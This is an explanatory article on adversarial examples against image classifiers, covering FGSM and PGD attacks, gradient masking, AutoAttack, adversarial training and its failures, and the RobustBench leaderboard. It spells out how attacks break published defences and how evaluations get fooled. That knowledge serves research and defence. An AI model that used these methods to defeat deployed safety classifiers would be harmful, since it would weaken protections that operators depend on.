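# Adversarial training, input transformations and architecture changes as defences against adversarial examples, and why adversarially trained models can still be broken

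## Adversarial examples, the three routes of defence, and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog, and the classifier labels it an aeroplane even though a person still sees a dog. In early work, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered picture often fools several networks with different designs and training data, a property known as transfer. The idea started with image classifiers, and researchers now also apply it to Go programs and language-model agents.

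Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, but most have not lasted. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched a decade of preprints and found about 1,650 papers that might propose a defence. They also count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it, is one of the few methods that attackers have not defeated completely, yet models trained this way still get many attacked inputs wrong. Understanding why it has done better than other defences, and why it still falls short, requires knowing what an attacker may do and how researchers count successes.

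### What counts as an adversarial example

The rules for the attacker make up the threat model: what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal version. A classifier g assigns a score to each class and picks the class with the highest score. Take an image x that it correctly places in class y. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

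argmaxₖ gₖ(x′) ≠ y, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and x′ is a valid image.

Here d is a distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In a valid image, every brightness value is between 0 and 1.

Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can become anything from 92 to 108, and every other value can change by as much at the same time. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is common for these images, could not do that but could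 change one value by half of the full range.

Both distances are rough proxies for whether a person would notice a difference. Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes thousands of pixel values by large amounts, but nothing that matters to a viewer. A model may therefore withstand every change within an ℓ∞ budget and still fail on a rotation, so a robustness figure means little without its threat model.

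### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain how a change too faint to notice can overturn a confident answer. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Adding η to the input x changes the score from w·x to w·x + w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget, which lets each value change by at most ε, the most damaging η moves every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative (or the reverse, to lower the score). The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or ε·m·n for n inputs whose weights have average size m.

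For a CIFAR-10 image, suppose that all 3,072 weights have size 0.01 and that ε is 8/255, about 0.0314. The worst-case shift is

0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

Now let chance pick the direction of each change and keep its size. Most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is

0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017.

The deliberate change is about 55 times as strong as a typical random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, 3,072, so it grows as inputs are added. This is why a classifier can withstand camera noise but fail under an attack of the same magnitude, and why testing a model on random noise reveals almost nothing about its behaviour under attack.

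Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable. They attributed the vulnerability of deep networks to the same effect, since designers build such networks to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. But many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the joins along the path from an image to its adversarial version. The path crossed many pieces, more than paths in random directions did, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. Neighbouring pieces might still have similar slopes, so the addition of many small effects may still be an approximate explanation for deep networks, though not an exact one.

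### From one gradient step to many

The linear argument also produced an attack. In a deep network there is no single list of weights to read off, but the gradient of the loss (the model's error on this image) tells the attacker which way to nudge each value. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes one full-sized step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is exactly the worst case for a linear model, but only a guess, though often a good one, for deep networks. At the same budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with an ℓ2 version, which divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, so values with steeper gradients change more.

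Projected gradient descent, PGD, replaces the single leap with many short steps. Starting from x, or from a random point within the budget, it repeats

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ),

where η is now the step size and P is the projection, which brings the image back inside the rules after each step. Under ℓ∞ the projection is simple clipping: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to the end of the range. Under ℓ2 the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. (Despite its name, the attack climbs: it raises the loss.)

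A common attack setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after four steps. The other six steps still matter because the attacker computes a new gradient at each point, and some values reverse direction once the rest of the image has changed.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed on images where the named one failed. Any successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, so a new attack can only lower the figure. Certified robustness gives a lower bound, based on proofs that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a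 given image. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on data such as CIFAR-10 when the budget was large.

The measured figure can be far from the true one, often because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This can happen by accident. PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every decision the same but pushes the probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in roughly this state, with gradients of zero at nearly every input value. When they divided its scores by a constant,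 which cannot change a model's robustness, the same attack gave a much lower and more accurate figure.

Their remedy for careless testing was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the tester nothing to tune.

The first attack in AutoAttack is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. This addresses ordinary PGD's dependence on a well-chosen step size. The second attack runs the same procedure on a different loss. In its basic form, this loss is the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, because the factor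 cancels. AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

FAB, the third attack, also uses gradients but searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class, whereas PGD looks for the worst point within a given budget. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 changes per image and keeps those that help the attack, so it can expose a defence whose gradients mislead the other three. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

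Measured robustness depends a good deal on the choice of attack. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.53% with the rescaled loss. When Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack set of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it was conclusive.

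Unlike an attack that treats every defence alike, an adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. The attacker might, for instance, change the attack's objective or replace a step that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation. The attacker's options depend on what they know about the defence. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has complete access to the defence, including its gradients. A grey-box attacker knows that the defence exists and can run inputs through it, but cannot compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker does not know that the defence exists. Other papers use these labels differently. The black-box attacker in *Keep It Real* may still use the gradients of the undefended classifier, whereas Square Attack is black-box in the stricter sense that it uses only the model's outputs.

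White-box adaptive testing makes sense even though few real attackers would have such access, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance stops working when the details leak or somebody guesses them. Also, the claim being tested is usually that few or no adversarial examples exist within the budget, and whether that is true doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.

### Three routes of defence

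Räber and colleagues divide defences into adversarial training, purification and architecture improvements. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and trains it to give the correct answer on the attacked inputs. Purification processes each input at test time, for example by compressing and reconstructing an image, to try to remove the attacker's pattern before classification. It belongs to a wider family, input transformations, which also includes cruder steps, such as random resizing, that are not meant to restore a natural image. Architecture changes alter the model's structure so that small changes to the input have less effect on its answer; one such design imitates features of the human eye.

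Each route has its own attraction. A purifier can sit in front of any existing classifier, with no retraining. A change of architecture promises robustness by design, without an attack to run during training. Adversarial training makes the developer run attacks throughout, and Räber and colleagues note two further costs: clean accuracy drops, and robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. What the developer gets in return was already visible in an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. A larger network of the kind that had misread 89.4% of attacked digits misread 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, which is what the arithmetic of random changes would lead one to expect. (A one-step attack is a weak test, so the 17.9% flatters the model.)

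Other researchers group these defences differently. Carlini and colleagues, whose benchmark tests whether language models can break published defences, list training, detection and purification. Unlike the three-way split, their list leaves out architecture changes and includes detection, in which a second classifier looks for tampered inputs and rejects them. Jie Zhang and colleagues, in a 2025 re-evaluation of the architecture defence *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, count adversarial training, certification and randomized smoothing as the approaches that have worked, leaving out purification and architecture changes. Their categories overlap, because randomized smoothing adds noise to the input at test time, as an input transformation would, and then offers a proof, as certification does.

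The three-way split is a convenient way to sort defences by whether the defender changes the training, the input or the model, but one defence can do several of these at once. Räber and colleagues cite *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* under both architecture and adversarial training, and they also list *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* under architecture. If such a hybrid scores well, readers can't tell from its label which component is responsible. Finding out requires removing the components one at a time. The split also makes the training route look more varied than it is for an attacker. When Carlini and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they kept only one or a few of the dozens of versions of adversarial training, reasoning that an attack on one would very probably work on the others.

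### Predictive but fragile features

Adversarial training and purification both rest on an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that natural images contain patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the correct label, and that a tiny change to an image can reverse these patterns. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favour visible features such as ears and tails over these patterns.

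They make this precise for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A "non-robust", or fragile, feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, the linear score from earlier is useful if y·f(x) averages 0.5. An attacker who can push the score by 0.96 lowers that average to −0.46, so the score then tends to favour the wrong class.

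In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a clear picture of a cat labelled "dog", for example. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. When they picked the target classes at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, each class had a fixed wrong target, so a network relying on the visible content would have learned to answer wrongly every time. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

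They needed the second version because visible cues can leak into the first. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy on randomly relabelled data. In the second version, which uses fixed targets, such leakage lowers the network's accuracy.

If this account is right, ordinary training will keep producing vulnerable models however much developers improve it, because fragile features raise clean accuracy. Developers have to penalise the use of these features, which training on attacked inputs does. Some loss of clean accuracy is then unsurprising, since the model stops using features that help it classify clean images. Räber and colleagues cite the same account as the motivation for purification, since removing fragile features should block attacks that exploit them. But a standard classifier also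 relies on those features for clean images, so removing them thoroughly should reduce its clean accuracy somewhat.

The most pointed reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), came within months. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He ran PGD against one network and, at every step, also adjusted the image so that ten other networks still classified it correctly. The resulting images fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, accuracy on ordinary test images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD examples in his set-up. He also devised a task with no fragile features in any reasonable sense, which was to distinguish nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. A classifier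 for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9, but a network that he trained until it had memorised the 10% of labels that were wrong could be fooled by changes of 0.01.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from fragile features, and they do make this point in a footnote to their paper. Their thesis requires only that some do, because those will remain after developers have fixed every bug. This seems a fair defence of the paper, though its title suggests a broader claim. If other adversarial examples have different causes, a method aimed only at fragile features, whether training or purification, may not stop them.

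In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether fragile features are "useful" beyond label prediction. They extracted robust and fragile features from CIFAR-10 and tested them in four kinds of learning, three of which use no labels, scoring each kind against its own performance on normal images. In the worst of the four, robust features retained 0.791 of that performance and fragile ones 0.307, so the fragile features look more like shortcuts for predicting labels than properties of the objects pictured. They also retested the 2019 paper's claim that ordinary training on images stripped of fragile features yields a robust model. One such model kept only 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so cleaning the data was not a substitute for adversarial training.

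A newer hypothesis, from Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), is that adversarial examples result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. On normal inputs few features are active, so the overlaps do little harm. An attacker can slightly activate many features that all interfere with the same target, and the small contributions add up much as they do in the linear classifier. In toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. If superposition is the main cause, reducing overlap to make a network more robust would also reduce the number of features it can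 store, which would be another reason adversarially trained models lose clean accuracy. When Gorton and Lewis made ResNet18 more robust, an indirect measure of overlap fell, but nobody has a way to reduce overlap directly in a real network and test whether it becomes more robust.

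## Image classifiers trained against PGD, and the attacks that still break them

Adversarial training in its present form dates from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). Earlier versions, including the one by Goodfellow and colleagues, trained on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues trained larger networks on PGD examples, published their code, and publicly invited others to break the result. They built one classifier for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Both have held up well against small ℓ∞ changes, the kind used in training, but are much less reliable against other changes. Researchers who tried to reduce the computation needed for training often ended up with models that had no robustness.

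### The worst case as a training target

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Inside the brackets, the attacker knows the weights and picks the change δ that raises the loss on image x the most. The developer then picks weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low, which is a stronger aim than resisting a list of known attacks. If the maximum loss is small enough for a given image, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image.

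Nobody can compute the maximum exactly except for very small networks, so PGD stands in for it. One training step for the CIFAR-10 model goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of 2/255 on every image, using the network's current gradients.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
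4. Throw the attacked images away and start on the next batch, because the new weights call for new attacks.

The third step may not make progress, because changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, so lowering the loss at the old worst δ might not lower the maximum. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem: for smooth functions, the gradient of the maximum with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at the maximising point. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since these networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

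To see how close PGD gets to the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images from each dataset. The runs found different changes to the image, nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were almost equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. But the final losses could all have been below the maximum by a similar amount. Croce and Hein later found some shortfall on these same models. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, and the loss levelled off below what their Auto-PGD reached.

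The network also has to be large enough. A robust classifier must separate the small cubes around the data points, not just the points themselves, and this takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, even though they learned successfully with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10 they used a standard design with layers ten times as wide.

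### What the training costs

Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Ordinary training takes one such pair of passes per weight update, while adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eleven. The CIFAR-10 recipe takes eight pairs, and the MNIST recipe, which uses 40 attack steps, takes 41.

Measured times agree with this count. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed one epoch of CIFAR-10 training at 104.94 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25.36 seconds with FGSM. The ratio is 4.1, close to the 4 expected from eight passes per update against two. The original CIFAR-10 code took 4,966 minutes on their graphics card, or nearly three and a half days. With a different network, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, they trained against the same seven-step attack in 69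 minutes. Most of these changes can also speed up ordinary training, so adversarial training still takes longer per update.

### Results, and why they survived re-evaluation

Mądry and colleagues reported these accuracies, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
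| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

For comparison, FGSM alone cut the same MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4% after ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker, and Mądry and colleagues called them "still far from satisfactory". An attacker who knows the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network can fool it on more than half of the test images.

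Even so, this was one of the few defences of its period to hold up under close testing. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven, including several input transformations, relied on blocking or scrambling gradients. Adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two were Mądry and colleagues' method and a close relative, which also used adversarial training and made weaker claims.

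Part of the explanation is that PGD training adds no component that blocks gradients, so an adaptive attacker has nothing to replace with a smooth approximation. Training also uses PGD, the attacker's main tool, and includes every example it finds in the next update.

A network could score well in training by making PGD fail, without becoming robust, so Athalye and colleagues proposed warning signs of this: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, examples made on another model beat direct attacks, random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, a larger budget doesn't raise the attacker's success, or an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%. The table includes checks for the first two. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 56.1% with one step to 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty, and examples made on a separate copy of the network lowered accuracy less than direct attacks did.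 Mądry and colleagues' evaluation also covered the other signs.

For very small networks, an exact solver can give better evidence of robustness than any attack. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST classifiers against PGD with a budget of 0.3, then used such a solver to show that 96.7% of test images were safe at a budget of 0.1. PGD had estimated 97.66%, so the robustness was real, but PGD overstated it by about one percentage point. The solver could not finish at the full budget of 0.3 or on datasets larger than MNIST.

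Croce and Hein found that both original models had lower robust accuracy under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack, than under ordinary PGD. Across their 43 ℓ∞ models, replacing the best version of PGD with Auto-PGD on the same loss lowered average robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. Auto-PGD thus corrected the measurements, whereas the adaptive attacks of 2018 had reduced the robust accuracy of most of the other defences to zero.

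### When the training attack is too weak

The PGD steps account for nearly all the extra computation, so developers have an obvious reason to use just one. But single-step training can reach a low loss in two ways. The network may become robust, or its loss surface may become so sharply curved around each image that one gradient step doesn't find an effective attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the second outcome occurs in practice.

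They examined a large classifier for ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs. Two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had helped train it on one-step attacks in earlier work. It looked robust because it misclassified 26.6% of images under the attack used in its training, compared with 22.0% of clean images. They then added a small random step before the same attack, to move the image out of the curved region before computing the gradient. The error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached only 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

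Adversarial training did more than make the network memorise the training attack. It also weakened the attack itself. Examples that Tramèr and colleagues made on the adversarially trained network were less effective against other networks too. One undefended classifier misclassified 39.2% of the examples made on an ordinary network of the same design, but 31.1% of those made on the trained one. The trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's, but it pointed in directions that were less useful to the attack.

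Adding the random step to the training attack didn't fix the problem. An MNIST model trained this way was over 90% accurate against the attack it was trained on, but 18.0% accurate against 20 steps of PGD.

They generated some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot affect. For one ImageNet classifier, this reduced the error under the strongest transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%, with clean error near 20%. The model ranked first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see their targets. It remained vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks, so it protects only against attackers who lack access to the network.

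Wong and colleagues later found one-step settings that do work. They varied the starting point and step size of FGSM on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, and tested each model with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
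| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

In both failures, the network is never trained on changes of intermediate size and can fail on all of them. A step of 8/255 from the original image moves every pixel value to the edge of the budget, unless its gradient is exactly zero. A step of 16/255 does the same from any starting point, since even a value that starts at −8/255 ends at +8/255. A random start with a shorter step produces changes throughout the allowed range.

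FGSM training with a random start is less effective than PGD training in Wong and colleagues' own results, although they describe the two as equally effective. Their best one-step model matches the 45.8% from 2017 but scores 4.6 points lower than their PGD-trained model under the same test. That loss may be acceptable, since one-step training takes a sixth of the computing time.

They named the failure catastrophic overfitting, and it happens abruptly. In a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a CIFAR-10 network learned normally until about the thirteenth pass through the data. Then its accuracy under PGD fell while its accuracy under FGSM jumped, on both training and test images. A developer who watched only the FGSM figure would have thought the model had improved. The same collapse occurred with a different one-step attack. *Towards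 Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to the gradient masking just described.

The simplest safeguard is to test against PGD during training and stop when accuracy against it drops. This raised the PGD accuracy of Wong and colleagues' first failed model from 0% to 38.86%, with 71.14% accuracy on clean images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several newer fixes, including N-FGSM and GradAlign. N-FGSM makes the perturbations stronger and skips the projection back into the budget. GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at the clean and attacked images, which directly discourages sharp curvature. The problem persists, and *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as the baseline for judging whether a method overcomes it.

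A weak training attack can also undermine a combined defence. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, and its designers added adversarial training with an attack adapted to the encoding. Athalye and colleagues found a stronger attack, and against it the combined model was significantly less robust than Mądry and colleagues' model, which used adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the perturbation that maximises the loss harder to find, both during training and for attackers.

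### Beyond the changes seen in training

Even a good approximation of the maximum covers only the changes allowed in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model with ε = 0.3 and found that its robust accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger values. Some drop is unavoidable, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any image into the same unreadable grey square. A classifier must give all these squares the same label, so it is right about one time in ten. Robust accuracy must therefore fall from 89.3% at 0.3 to roughly 10% by 0.5. But digits are still readable just past 0.3, so the sharp drop there is a weakness of the model.

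A likely reason for this sudden drop in robustness is a peculiarity of MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues note that rounding every pixel to black or white makes a classifier about as robust as adversarial training does. Most pixel values are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding removes a change of 0.3, but a change of more than 0.5 flips the rounded value. A network that had learned something similar would be very robust up to its training budget and fragile soon after.

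Training a photograph classifier for a larger perturbation budget lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, one-step adversarial training by Wong and colleagues gave 60.90% clean and 43.43% robust accuracy at 2/255. Training and testing at 4/255 gave 55.45% and 30.18%.

PGD may fail to reveal a model's weakness under other distances. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST model stayed quite accurate under ℓ2 changes of up to 4.5. A change of that size would let an attacker shift 81 of the 784 values by 0.5 each, enough to defeat rounding. But rounding also flattens the gradient nearly everywhere, so PGD would struggle to find such a change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that MNIST models trained against ℓ∞ attacks mask gradients for other distances, so much of the apparent ℓ2 robustness may have been an artefact of the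 test. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the model using the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Athalye and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that adversarial training gives only limited robustness under other distances.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some data, resistance to one kind of change rules out resistance to another. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 times the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 300 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

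An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature from an average of 0.03 to −0.03, after which their sum gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. That budget is too small to change the strong feature from +1 to −1. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can make that change, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2 out of 300. The ℓ1 attacker can therefore fool a classifier that relies on the strong feature, and the ℓ∞ attacker can fool one that relies on the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier, however it combines the features, has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

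Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same thing for rotations and small shifts. If the features form a grid and an attacker can shift the picture by up to three pixels each way, the strong feature can end up in any of 49 places. A classifier can ignore those places and depend on the weak features, but then an ℓ∞ attack defeats it. As the number of places grows, the lower limit on average error approaches 50%. Real photographs are far more complicated, and they say that such proofs don't necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Still, in earlier experiments, ℓ∞ training had sometimes made image classifiers more vulnerable to rotations, as one would expect from the example.

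Some attacks don't fit these distances. In *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples*, Warren He (2018) tried one attack that slides pixels sideways instead of changing their brightness, and another that uses a second neural network to generate the perturbation. Adversarially trained models were less robust to these than to the well-known attacks.

More recent work suggests that the choice of test budget still matters a great deal. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest change that fools a model on each image, then plotted the share of images that survive at each budget. They did this for ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts how many values change. Rankings based on AutoAttack were unstable away from the usual test budget. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet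 models shifted by at least two. A shift in rank is weaker evidence than a collapse in accuracy, because a model can drop several places while losing little accuracy. Still, a developer who picks the top model at 8/255 may not have picked the best one for an attacker with a different budget.

### Training on several attacks at once

A natural response is to train on the other attacks too. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) argue in *NADD* that retraining a whole network for each new attack is impractical, though they have a stake in this claim because they propose a purifier as the alternative. Training on several known kinds of change from the start would avoid some of the retraining, and Tramèr and Boneh tested how well this works.

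To train against several types of attack, the "max" method runs every attack on each image and trains on whichever example gives the highest loss, while the "avg" method trains on all of the examples. The amount of computation grows with the number of attack types. With three types and ten steps each, the attacks alone take 30 forward and backward passes per update, compared with ten for a single type. Combining separately trained models does not solve the problem, because two classifiers that each resist one kind of change may together resist neither.

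Tramèr and Boneh trained some CIFAR-10 models against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes, and others against ℓ∞ changes as well as rotations and shifts. These models usually misclassified an additional 5 to 10% of images compared with models trained against one attack. The true increase may be larger. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) point out that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from random points, which might lower the accuracies further.

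Losing five to ten points could be acceptable in exchange for broader protection. The MNIST result is more worrying. Tramèr and Boneh's model, trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, appeared robust under gradient attacks, but attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. A joint model had seemed achievable because other researchers had already built separate MNIST models that strongly resisted each type of attack. Tramèr and Boneh's model had learned to withstand ℓ∞ changes but masked its gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. One-step training is known to cause the same masking, but here it arose in training with strong, multi-step attacks. The result is also evidence against Mądry and colleagues' hope that PGD could stand in for every gradient-based attack, at least outside the distance measure used in training. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks instead,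 which would require a lot of computation.

An attacker can also combine different kinds of change, for instance by adding noise at half the allowed strength and rotating the image by half the allowed angle. Combining two kinds of noise was no more effective than using the better one for each image, both in theory for linear classifiers and in tests on CIFAR-10 networks. Combining noise with a rotation was more effective than either alone, even against models trained on both.

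## The RobustBench record: how far adversarial training has come and what it costs

The CIFAR-10 classifier from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best model on RobustBench, the most widely used public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, reaches 73.71%. Most of the gain came from training larger networks on far more images, still with a variant of adversarial training against PGD. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 87.14% to 93.68%, but it remains lower than that of ordinary classifiers, and researchers disagree about whether this gap is avoidable.

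### What the leaderboard ranks

The leaderboard has a separate table for each dataset and kind of change. On CIFAR-10 the attacker may make ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 or ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and on ImageNet ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ask entrants for a public paper and the trained model, and they run AutoAttack themselves. If someone later finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the model's "best known" robust accuracy and ranks the model by that.

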